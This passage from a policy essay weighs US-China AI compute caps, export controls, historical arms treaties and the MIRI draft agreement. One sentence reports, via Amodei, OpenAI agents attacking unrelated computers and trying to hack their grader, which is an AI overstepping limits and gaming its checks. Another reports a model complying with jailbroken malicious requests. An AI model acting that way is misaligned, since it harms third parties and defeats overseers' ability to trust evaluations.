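These phrases are also older than the slowdown debate. The Nation's *China urges against drawing 'ideological lines' in AI development* reports that Guo objected to the "generalization of national security concept" in February 2025, in reply to a speech by Vice President JD Vance. In June 2026 his colleague Mao Ning said that AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). Because officials use the same language about a speech, a chip ban and a safety proposal, readers can learn little from it about the terms they would accept.

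Analysts have offered their own readings of China's position. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* says that Beijing takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, goes further, predicting that China will refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. Both readings are plausible, but neither is a Chinese policy. Poe Zhao, who writes about Chinese technology, is more careful in an interview with The Indian Express. He reads Guo's answer as a response to Amodei's framing, not as a position on any particular way of slowing AI down. He expects Beijing to judge a proposal to slow AI down by both its safety benefits and its effect on competition.

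The evidence doesn't show that China has rejected a compute cap. Nobody appears to have offered it one, and by staying vague, China can still agree to one later on better terms.

### Geneva, May 2024

One formal meeting between the two governments on AI risk is fairly well documented. It took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Xi and President Biden agreed to it in California. The Chinese readout, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, names Yang Tao of the foreign ministry as the Chinese chair and lists the American Commerce Department, which runs the export controls, among the participants.

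Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the American delegation arrived with high hopes and soon lost them. The Chinese side dismissed the danger of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing saw as one more attempt to hold China back. The official Chinese account, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), is more polite. It describes an in-depth and constructive exchange on the risks of AI, and says China also stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression". PBS reported that the Americans also complained about Chinese misuse of AI. China raised the restrictions in all these accounts, which differ mainly on how much of the day went to other subjects.

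Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser at the time, told the Los Angeles Times two years later that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American initiative to limit a capability "as being a trap". This is the most direct evidence for the Chinese objection from a senior American, and he had reason to prefer a more flattering explanation. It is still his reading of Chinese officials, but he helped design the export controls, so he may have understood better than most why they wouldn't trust him.

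Sullivan had another explanation for what happened in Geneva. He thought that Chinese officials didn't take artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, as seriously as the Americans did, and so found talk of losing control over it rather abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that China is uninterested in such systems and thinks it has fallen behind. The newspaper adds that China has often pleaded weakness in negotiations and won concessions that Washington later regretted, as when it joined the World Trade Organization. If China is doing the same here, its complaint about a trap is partly a negotiating tactic.

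Later events support Sullivan on the first point. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, that Chinese leaders treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while China's models lagged, and have taken it more seriously as the models approached the frontier. In the same collection, Rebecca Arcesati calls the July 2026 speech Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI. Chinese complaints about chip restrictions have not faded as this concern has grown. If Chinese officials had raised export controls in Geneva only because the rest of the agenda did not interest them, they would probably say less about the controls now.

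China did accept one limit on AI in 2024. In Peru that November, Xi and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The rule was the same for both countries and did not reduce either one's supply of chips. The Fudan researchers note that the two governments never scheduled a second round of the Geneva talks after Trump took office.

### China and nuclear limits

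China has faced this kind of offer before, over nuclear weapons. In July 1963, when China was about a year away from its first nuclear test, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. In a statement on 31 July, the Chinese government called the treaty "a big fraud" and accused the three powers of trying to consolidate their nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union had made a similar complaint about the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy.

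The Chinese accusation had some basis. The treaty allowed underground tests, so the established powers could continue their programmes, and the United States alone carried out roughly 700 more by 1992. A newcomer would have had to begin with underground testing, which was more difficult. President Kennedy also had China in mind. He instructed Averell Harriman, who negotiated the treaty in Moscow, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would help to limit or prevent Chinese nuclear development, or accept American action to that end. Khrushchev wasn't interested. China exploded its first bomb on a tower in the Xinjiang desert on 16 October 1964 and said it was breaking the nuclear powers' monopoly.

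At first, the rest of the record seems to follow a simple rule, in which China builds a weapon and then agrees to limits on it. China tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons while promising them access to civilian nuclear energy, opened for signature in 1968, but China didn't join until March 1992. It conducted six nuclear tests while diplomats were negotiating a comprehensive test ban between 1994 and 1996, the last on 29 July 1996. It then announced a moratorium and signed the ban on 24 September, the first day it could. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the test ban.

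The rule explains China's response to the test bans well. China refused a ban before it had tested any weapons and accepted one after finishing a final series of tests, which outside analysts think gave it smaller warheads for a new generation of missiles. But the rule is a poor explanation for China's long delay in joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty recognises as a nuclear power any country that exploded a device before 1967, so China could have joined in 1968, kept its bombs and helped to stop its neighbours from building their own, but it waited 24 years. Maoist hostility to superpower treaties, the split with Moscow and China's later wish for diplomatic respectability explain the delay better than a need to catch up.

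France's record is very similar to China's. It also refused to sign the 1963 test ban treaty, kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and ended its last series of tests in January 1996. So the pattern may be typical of late nuclear powers rather than specific to China. India also got the bomb but never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, partly because it would not have counted as a nuclear power under the treaty's terms. Catching up did not lead India to sign a treaty that still gave it a lower status.

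When China stopped testing in 1996, it had caught up enough for its own purposes but was nowhere near parity with the United States. It had carried out 45 tests, while the United States had carried out more than 1,000. By most outside estimates, it had fewer than 250 warheads to America's 11,000 or so.

China has treated limits on the number of warheads differently. In 2020, the Trump administration wanted China to join its arms talks with Russia. Fu Cong, who then ran arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, said China would take part "the next day" if the United States reduced its arsenal to China's level. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, put the American arsenal at 3,708 warheads in 2024, when China had about 500. China has kept adding to its arsenal and declining the talks.

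If the nuclear record is any guide, Beijing would be more open to a ceiling on training runs, set at a level its companies could reach, than to a count of chips that recorded its inferiority. But it is easier to say how many warheads are enough than how much compute is. A few hundred warheads that can survive an attack will deter almost anyone, and the next thousand add little. Extra compute may keep being useful, so China may never reach a level at which it is content to stop. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, has a more basic objection to the comparison. He says in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that arms control is not a suitable framework at this stage, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data.

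### The Washington Naval Treaty

Japan agreed in 1922 to limit its navy to a fixed share of what its rivals had, a kind of limit that was not in any nuclear treaty China signed. The Washington Naval Treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that each of five countries could keep.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Share of the American allowance |
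|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 100% |
| Britain | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 175,000 | 33% |

Japan had asked for 70%, and the missing ten points mattered to its navy for military reasons as well as pride. Japanese planners believed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack needed about 1.5 times the strength of the defender. By that rule, the Americans should lose to a Japanese fleet at 70%, when they would have 1.43 times its strength, but win against one at 60%, when they would have 1.67 times. Japan gave way partly because American codebreakers were reading its delegation's telegrams, so Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes knew that it would take 60% if he held out.

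Japan signed mainly because it couldn't afford the alternative. The navy took about a third of the national budget in 1921, with a huge building programme still to pay for. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, had promoted that programme himself, but he concluded that Japan could not fight the United States without borrowing, and that only the United States could lend enough.

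In return, the United States agreed in Article XIX not to build new fortifications or naval bases in the Philippines or Guam, and Britain accepted the same limit for Hong Kong. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt, and Japan had to leave its own outlying islands as they were. An American fleet sent to fight near Japan would therefore have to cross thousands of miles of ocean from Hawaii with no first-class base at the other end. Japan was probably the stronger power in its own waters, even though it had only 60% of the American strength on paper.

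The United States also made a real sacrifice. Congress had authorised 16 capital ships in 1916, but the navy completed only three of them as planned. It converted two into aircraft carriers and scrapped or cancelled the other 11.

Even so, many Japanese officers never stopped resenting the ratio. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval adviser, had opposed it and reportedly declared that war with America had begun that day. The navy split between supporters and opponents of the treaty. In 1924 Congress barred Japanese immigrants, which made it easier to present the ratio as one more insult. In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, extended the 60% ratio to heavy cruisers, at least on paper, though it gave Japan about 70% in smaller ships overall and equality in submarines. The Japanese prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, forced it through over the naval staff's objections. A nationalist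 shot him that November, and he died of the wound the following year.

By 1934 the treaty's opponents had pushed most of its defenders out of the navy's leadership. Japan proposed a common upper limit for all the major navies, and the United States and Britain refused. On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

Japan's exit from the naval treaty is a fair warning about fixed ratios, but the ratio was not the only cause. Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced its departure from the League of Nations in 1933, and a government on that course would probably have left a more generous treaty too. The ratio did give the militarists a grievance that anyone could understand, since even people who didn't follow naval policy could see that three is less than five.

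One reply is that Japan did better with the ratio than it would have done without it. The American economy was several times the size of Japan's. At the end of 1941 Japan's fleet was about 70% the size of the American one, and Japanese planners expected that to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944. The main cause was a law of July 1940 in which Congress authorised 1.3 million tons of new warships, about four times the whole capital-ship allowance that Japan had resented. Officers who had called 60% intolerable now expected 30%, and the forecast became an argument for attacking before the ratio got worse. This is close to the case Powell describes, in which a declining country uses its strength before losing it.

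The reply isn't quite conclusive. Congress passed the 1940 law after Germany had conquered France, and in the early 1920s it was tired of paying for battleships. It didn't even build all the smaller ships the treaties allowed. Without the treaty, Japan might have held 60% or more for a decade while Congress lost interest. But Japan would have had to pay for the ships, and would have had no promise about Guam and the Philippines. On balance, Katō Tomosaburō seems to have been right that the treaty was a good bargain, at least while Japan wanted to avoid a war.

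China would need more persuading than Katō did. A freeze on installed compute today would give it about 20% of the American level, a third of the proportion that Japan found humiliating. Katō also agreed with the Americans about who would win an open race, while many people in China do not expect to lose this one. And Japan could build its allotted 315,000 tons of battleships in its own shipyards without American permission. The United States didn't cut off its scrap iron and oil until 1940 and 1941. A Chinese government that signed a freeze with the export controls still in place would be accepting a smaller share than Japan did, and it would need its rival's permission to buy many of the best chips the treaty allowed.

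## The American case: keep the lead and bargain from it

Some Americans who want an agreement with China see the export controls as the way to get one. They argue that no government gives up a race it expects to win, so Beijing will accept limits only if it is losing. If Washington let China catch up in compute before the talks, it would give away its main advantage and then have to ask a much stronger rival to stop. Countries that sign arms treaties give up weapons as part of the deal rather than disarming first in the hope of getting one.

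The bargaining arithmetic supports part of this. Suppose again that each government would give up 10 percentage points of its expected share to avoid a race. If both expect the controls to hold China at 8% of the world's compute, the United States would allow it up to 18%, and China would accept almost any share. But if the United States gave up its lead before negotiating, by selling China enough chips to bring both countries to 45%, and both expected the tie to last, China would insist on at least 35%.

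A deal would still be possible at parity, because both governments would prefer any Chinese share between 35% and 55% to a race. A race between equals might also be more dangerous than one with a clear leader, which would give both governments more reason to avoid it. The United States would lose its favourable terms, but China would still have a reason to sign unless its leaders thought they were about to pull ahead.

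### Whether China thinks it is losing

The threat works only if Beijing believes it, and the hardware gap gives Beijing good reason to. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, cites a forecast that Huawei's total output of computing power, already tiny beside Nvidia's, will fall to 2% of it next year. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) expected the advantage to compound, because a country with more compute can run more of the experiments that lead to better models.

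Chinese executives have said much the same about chips. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been. He estimated that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power to get the same results.

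The case is weaker for models. According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, China has kept narrowing the gap despite the restrictions. A government that sees its companies only half a year behind with a fraction of the chips may decide it can accept continuing the race.

China can also make the race harder for the United States. NDTV reports that Washington has avoided harsher measures against smuggling and distillation, and that its main difficulty is holding China back without provoking new restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in missiles, drones and other high-tech products. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says American data centres also depend on many Chinese components.

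Pressure strong enough to make China negotiate could also persuade it to act before the gap becomes permanent. This is Powell's problem of the declining country again. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that China might move against Taiwan, which makes nearly all the leading chips, or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI.

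### Why Anthropic wants the lead for its own sake

Anthropic expects a lead to give Washington leverage, and it thinks safety talks with China will go best when the American advantage is large. But it would want the lead even if there were nothing to negotiate. It argues that the country with the most capable systems will shape the rules for everyone else, and that AI could let an authoritarian government carry out surveillance and repression without depending on the people who do it now. It also expects AI to speed up military research. If a Chinese lab had been the first to build a model like Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which finds software flaws and combines them into attacks, the Chinese government would have had first use of it.

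Anthropic also thinks a large lead would make AI development safer. When a rival is close behind, developers have less time to test their models, and governments hesitate to regulate. The company considers Chinese laboratories less careful than American ones. As of last year, only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any results from safety evaluations. In tests by an American government centre, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting past safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures mostly concern misuse by customers, and are weaker evidence about which country's developers are more likely to lose control of a powerful system.

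Anthropic's goal is to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It asks Washington to block smuggled and rented chips, tighten the controls on chipmaking tools, punish distillation and promote exports of American AI. A 12-month lead is plausible, since the Institute for Progress's estimate implies a lead of about 13 months if China could no longer learn from American models. But 24 months looks very ambitious. If each doubling of the American advantage in training compute adds the same amount of time to the lead, that advantage would have to grow from 16 times to about 170 times. Anthropic would probably answer that AI systems will soon do much of the research themselves, so the leader will pull away faster than past trends suggest.

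Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive asked American companies to give up some of the lead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time to make their systems reliably follow human intentions. But he opposes any slowdown longer than the US lead over China, because he expects that projects linked to the Communist Party would then overtake American ones, in a passage that Shultz (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. Amodei agrees with Treasury Secretary Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. He argues that Chinese developers might lose control of their systems, or keep control and use them to dominate democracies militarily, for example with drones.

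This explains why Amodei asks for a slowdown and tighter chip controls in the same essay. With a seven-month lead, American companies could slow down by seven months before China caught up, which is less than the year or two he wants. If controls stretched the lead to 18 months, they could slow down by 18. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* calls the combination an unresolved tension, but it is fairly consistent from the American side. But the plan requires China to fall further behind so that American companies can be cautious.

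Shultz objects that Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI, and that American companies are less careful to prevent such failures than Amodei claims. Amodei's own essay partly supports Shultz. It says that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computers unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them, and that milder incidents have happened at Anthropic. Bauschard objects that "lead" is too vague. A country could have the best model while its rival has more robots and factories, and Amodei doesn't explain how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination.

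### A fixed ratio through managed chip sales

A more flexible version of the American position would let China buy chips while the US keeps its lead at a chosen size. In *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026) take as given that the Trump administration wants to sell, and ask how it could do so without losing the advantage. They write that American policy generally aimed to stay a generation or two ahead in key technologies until 2022, when the Biden administration decided to seek the largest lead possible. They want to return to a relative lead, but measure it in total compute instead of chip generations.

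They would limit exports to chips no better than the best that Chinese companies make in commercial quantities. Nvidia could then compete with Huawei, but Chinese developers wouldn't automatically benefit from faster American progress. Prototypes wouldn't count, so China couldn't raise the limit by building a few advanced chips. The H200 seems to exceed this limit, since it has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50% more memory bandwidth.

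Phillips-Robins and Tan would also cap the number of chips sold to China. They estimate that the United States has 9 to 12 times as much compute as China, and they suggest a target ratio of 8 or 9. The January rule instead lets Chinese customers buy half as many H200s as American customers do. Phillips-Robins and Tan think this could mean 2 million chips, twice the Institute for Progress's figure, and consider it too generous.

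Suppose the United States has 1,000 units of compute and China has 100. If the American total grows to 1,800 in a year, a target of nine to one allows China 200. If Chinese factories supply 40 of the additional 100 units, Washington can license exports of the other 60. If they supply all 100, it licenses none. If they supply 150, the ratio falls to about seven to one, and Washington can't restore it by cutting exports, which are already at zero. The scheme therefore holds the ratio only while Chinese production stays small.

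John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, has proposed a stricter rule. It would allow sales only while the United States had at least ten times as much compute as China, and the intelligence agencies would estimate the ratio each year. Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are good at this kind of commercial research, and warn that the effects of a mistake would last as long as the chips. Even Huawei's output in 2025 is disputed. The administration estimated it at 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 800,000.

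The overall ratio is a bigger problem. Pilz and colleagues' data imply about five to one, and Epoch AI's imply about seven to one. If either figure is right, China is already over its allowance, and neither scheme would permit any sales.

Managed sales don't need China's signature, so they are easier to introduce than a treaty. But a treaty that set the compute ratio at nine to one would allow China 11% of the American level, roughly half of what a freeze at today's five to one would allow.

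### What China would get for signing

To use its lead as leverage, the United States has to make a promise as well as a threat. China has to believe that the race will go badly if it refuses and that its position will improve if it signs. If American negotiators insist on the same controls either way, they have threatened China without promising it anything.

A freeze alone would appeal mainly to a Chinese government that expected to fall further behind, and even that government would need a way to replace worn-out chips. Washington would therefore have to relax export controls at least enough for China to maintain the compute the cap allows. To persuade a Chinese government that expected to catch up, Washington would also have to give up part of its lead.

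Amodei doesn't go that far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he asks the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Chinese commentators had already objected to this combination in his first essay. Xiang Ligang, one of those Stan cites, called it hostile.

That objection may not rule out every agreement. The New Indian Express describes four levels of agreement in Amodei's essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Shultz reports that Amodei thinks the two countries could probably sign the first. Neither would give up much by signing it, so the United States would need little leverage to get it. A pause would keep China behind for as long as it lasted, so the controls would be the natural thing for the United States to offer in exchange.

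Washington may not be free to trade the controls away. The United States introduced them to keep its lead, and no administration appears to have offered to lift them in return for limits on AI. Congress may make such a deal harder by writing controls into law, because a president can withdraw a Commerce Department rule but needs Congress to repeal a law. In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to control remote access to chips, though the Senate has not passed the bill. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei supports three more bills, MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

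The United States arguably has plenty of leverage already and lacks trust. Defenders of the controls reply that the diplomatic damage dates from 2022 and that relaxing the controls now would not undo it. Relaxing them probably would not undo all of it, but a government that lifts a restriction usually regains some goodwill. The New Indian Express makes a related point using a formal model of the race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, when the leader would pause but the follower would sprint, the follower changes its mind because it fears catastrophe more, not because it has fewer chips. The newspaper notes that Amodei gives chips three paragraphs but covers the exchange of incident reports with China in a single sentence. The result depends on the model's assumptions, but it suggests that evidence of danger could change China's position where pressure doesn't.

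### What the United States could trade

The possible concessions differ mostly in how easily Washington could take them back. A concession that is easy to reverse protects the United States if China cheats, but it is worth less to China, which has to worry that the United States will cheat.

Washington can restore access to rented compute quickly and withdraw it just as quickly. A Chinese company that trains its models in a Malaysian data centre could lose access as soon as relations worsened. That makes restoring access the safest concession for the United States, but by itself it would do little to persuade China that the American lead was temporary.

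Chip sales last longer, because Washington can stop the next shipment but the chips already in China will run for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips it imported before the rules changed in 2023. Sales are also easy to divide, so negotiators could match each shipment to a step that China takes. It is harder to find a chip that Beijing wants. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April, but their government has since steered them towards domestic chips. Offering more H200s would therefore win few concessions from that government, which would be the one signing the treaty. Blackwell chips would probably win more, but would also reduce the American lead more.

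The controls on chipmaking tools matter most. The essential machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Without them, the Chinese foundry SMIC has been stuck for years at its 7-nanometre process. According to CSIS, Chinese chipmakers might now be at or near parity with the world's best if the first Trump administration had not blocked sales of the machines to China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, ranked chips and chipmaking tools together as the most significant factor within American control that could let China close the gap.

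A foundry can use such a machine for many years, and its engineers keep what they learn from it. The United States and its allies could still withhold servicing and spare parts, which would hurt production without ending it. The tools' lasting value attracts China because it could then replace its own chips without anyone's permission. The danger for the United States is that China could take the tools, build up its industry and then leave the agreement. Washington would also need Dutch consent to offer the tools.

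Access to American models falls in between. Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority Chinese ownership in September 2025. It could readmit them or shut them out again in a day, but they would keep whatever they had learned from its models in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports a campaign in which Alibaba collected 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. Anthropic says new safeguards have cut the data that such campaigns collect by 90–99%, though it expects people to find ways around them. If the safeguards hold, permission to use American models will be worth more to China than when companies could take what they wanted without it.

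### The case against any cap

Some Americans would refuse even a favourable deal. President Trump opposes slowing down because he thinks the United States must not lose its lead. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins". Bessent has said that if China took the lead, nothing else would matter. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump and thinks even Amodei's limited slowdown would help Beijing.

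The strongest practical argument for this position is that China might cheat. The New Indian Express points out that satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering routine questions. This is a serious objection to limiting the speed of AI research, but a less serious one to capping installed compute, because inspectors can count chips.

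Amodei's November essay gives other reasons to reject a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, but he also expects great benefits from the technology and believes companies can build it safely. Only the first reason is about China. Zvi would like him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects he wouldn't. If Zvi is right, no Chinese concession would win Amodei's support for such a pause.

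Slowing down may also shrink the American lead less than people fear, because China might slow down too. ChinaTalk expects this to happen to some extent, since Chinese companies save so much effort by following American ones. If American laboratories held each new model back for another six months, Chinese laboratories would have to wait about six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change.

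A limit on American compute would shorten the lead by more, but probably by less than people expect. The Institute for Progress estimates that each halving of the American compute advantage would shorten the lead by a little over three months. American laboratories could give up half their training compute and still have an advantage worth almost ten months, before accounting for any copying. ChinaTalk concludes that such restrictions would shrink the lead but not eliminate it. Its estimates are rough. If the new safeguards against distillation work, Chinese progress will depend less on the American pace, but China will also start from further behind.

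If ChinaTalk is right, the United States could accept some limits without much risk, and might not need China's agreement to start. But someone who believes that a Chinese lead would decide everything cannot easily use the controls as leverage, because any concession large enough to interest Beijing would make that lead more likely.

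## Equal national caps

The simplest answer to the charge of permanent inferiority is to give both countries the same limit. A Chinese negotiator could defend that at home without explaining a ratio. But "equal" has several meanings, which allow very different amounts of compute.

### Equal in what?

The mildest version is a single ceiling on training runs. It is the easiest to sign because neither country would have to give up any chips, but the United States would still have five times as much compute as China for everything else and could break out of the agreement much faster. A government that wanted parity would ask for equal installed compute. It could also ask for compute in proportion to population or economic output, as some countries have argued for with greenhouse gas emissions.

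In the running example, the United States and China have 90 of the world's 100 units of compute between them. The table divides those 90 units in different ways, using rough population and output figures for 2025.

| Rule | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Current stocks | 75 | 15 |
| Same total for each country | 45 | 45 |
| Output at market exchange rates | 55 | 35 |
| Output adjusted for local prices | 38 | 52 |
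| Population | 18 | 72 |

Someone could defend any of the last four rows as fair. The choice between the two measures of output is enough to determine which country gets more compute. Allocating by population would favor China most, but Beijing might regret proposing it, because India has slightly more people and could then claim just as much compute. Equal totals need no formula, so there is less to argue about, but they only make sense between countries that accept each other as peers, since nobody would give Belgium the same allowance as China.

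### Levelling down and levelling up

Suppose the cap is 15 units per country, which is China's present stock. China would give up nothing, while the United States would have to stop using 60 of its 75 units, or 80% of its chips. Those 60 units are about 10 million H100-equivalents, based on Stanford's estimate of the world total. They would cost about $320 billion at the 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s. The hardware is probably worth less, because newer chips provide the same compute for less money, but the figure also leaves out the buildings and the lost business.

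If American companies only switched off their surplus chips, they could switch them back on in a breakout and train the forbidden model from the earlier example in four months, while China would need 20. China would therefore want inspectors to watch the United States destroy the chips. It would be much harder to persuade Washington to destroy chips than to switch them off, because the United States couldn't get destroyed chips back if China cheated.

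A low limit also makes cheating more worthwhile. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers have moved 660,000 H100-equivalents of compute into China, or about 4 units. A hidden stock of that size would add more than a quarter to a limit of 15 units, but only about 5% to a limit of 75.

Levelling up means setting the limit at 75 units. The United States stops adding compute, but no American company has to switch any off, and China may build until it has five times its present compute. To reach the limit, China would need another 60 units, more than half of all the AI compute in the world today. Unless Washington lifted its export controls, China would be allowed parity but would not reach it for many years. If China did catch up, the world would have 160 units instead of 100, and both countries could train the forbidden model in four months, even though the treaty is meant to make AI development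 slower and safer.

A limit of 45 units each would avoid some of these problems. The United States could sell its surplus of 30 units to China, so the world total would stay the same and each country would need almost seven months for a breakout. American companies would recover some of their money. But Washington would be letting China buy a huge number of the chips it now refuses to license, so this may be the hardest version to get through Congress.

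### Whose data centres count

The remaining 10 units are in other countries. For simplicity, this example assumes that American allies own all of them and that the treaty does not count them. With a limit of 15 units each, the United States and its allies would have 25 units and China would have 15, or 60% as many. Japan came to resent the same proportion after 1922. With a limit of 75 units each, China would have 88% as many. Leaving out the allies therefore matters much more when the limit is low.

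If the allies' 10 units of compute counted toward an American cap of 15, the United States could keep only 5 at home, and no president would sign that. If allied compute didn't count and could keep growing, American companies could build their next data centres in Canada or the Gulf and use them from California.

So a treaty would have to either limit every country or count chips by who uses them. Counting by user would also affect China, since Chinese companies get about a fifth of their compute from data centres abroad. It would also be harder to check, because an inspector can see where a chip is but has to trust records to learn who is using it.

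### The MIRI draft

The most detailed plan for an equal limit is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It sets equal limits on training runs, but not on each country's total stock of chips. It would ban any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which inspectors would monitor. Smaller runs would not need approval.

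The ceiling is very low by current standards. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times the permitted compute. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Scher and his colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because the same amount of compute produces better models every year.

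A low ceiling also treats the two countries more equally than a high one. By their calculations, 100,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours, and 1,000 would need 12 days. Many Chinese companies have 1,000 chips. The same 100,000 chips would take almost four months to reach a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, and most Chinese developers could never get near it. Only American developers would get much use out of the higher limit, even though it applied to both countries.

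People could keep running models trained before the agreement. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models above the ceiling, and anyone could download many of them, so governments couldn't realistically take them back. Developers could train these models further, but using no more than 10²³ FLOP, about 3% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

The rules for chips cover any cluster bigger than 16 H100-equivalents, which is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Each country would have 120 days to put such clusters in declared facilities, where inspectors would check that the chips were running permitted work. If the inspectors couldn't tell, the operator would have to turn the chips off. Clusters of 16 or fewer could stay outside the system, because 16 H100s would take two years to reach the ceiling. There is no national limit on the number of chips, though the body in charge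 could restrict worldwide chip production each year.

The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, because inspectors would eventually have to worry about home computers if training methods kept improving. The ban extends to designing better AI chips.

The United States and China would run the agreement together through an Executive Council, which other countries might join later. All of its decisions would require consensus, and either government could veto the technical body that carries out inspections. Any run above 10²² FLOP would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector on site. A Chinese inspector could therefore block a medium-sized project at an American company, and an American inspector could do the same in China.

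Beijing would probably prefer this version to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That draft has the same training limits but a 15-member council that decides most things by majority. China would have one vote on the council, while the United States, Britain and France would have three between them.

The exit terms are harder on the leader. A country leaving the agreement would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. In the running example, the United States would lose 75 units by leaving and China would lose 15. It isn't clear who could make either country comply, although the draft permits sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities.

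### What the United States would lose and keep

Scher and his colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". American companies could no longer use their extra chips to train bigger models, and much of their research would become illegal. They would have to show inspectors the code and data for every monitored run, and the technical body would pass information about those runs to both governments. Nvidia would have to stop improving its AI chips. The U.S. government would need China's consent to change the rules.

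But the United States would keep more of its lead than this admission suggests. Its best models were trained with far more compute than the new cap allows, so Chinese developers couldn't legally train equivalents while the agreement lasted. American companies would also have five times as many chips to run their models on. If a country's wealth or power depends on how many AI workers it can run, China would still be far behind.

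The rules on chipmaking could hurt China even more. The technical body would normally approve sales of finished chips between members, but the rule would not oblige the United States to license them. Every sale of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus, so the United States could veto any ASML sale to China. China could veto machines for American factories in return, but TSMC and its American customers already have the advanced production lines that China lacks.

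The draft also restricts "advancements" in making AI chips. It's unclear whether the Chinese foundry SMIC would break this rule by developing a process that TSMC has used for years. If so, China's chip industry could be stuck at its current level for decades, since the agreement has no end date and Scher and his colleagues think the halt might have to last that long. A Chinese negotiator would want to settle this before signing, because an equal cap on training would not make up for a permanent disadvantage in chips.

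### From SALT I to Vladivostok

In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union tried unequal limits first and then equal ones. In May 1972 they signed the SALT I interim agreement, which froze their missile forces for five years. It limited the United States to 1,054 land-based missile silos and the Soviet Union to 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. It also allowed the Soviet Union more missiles on submarines.

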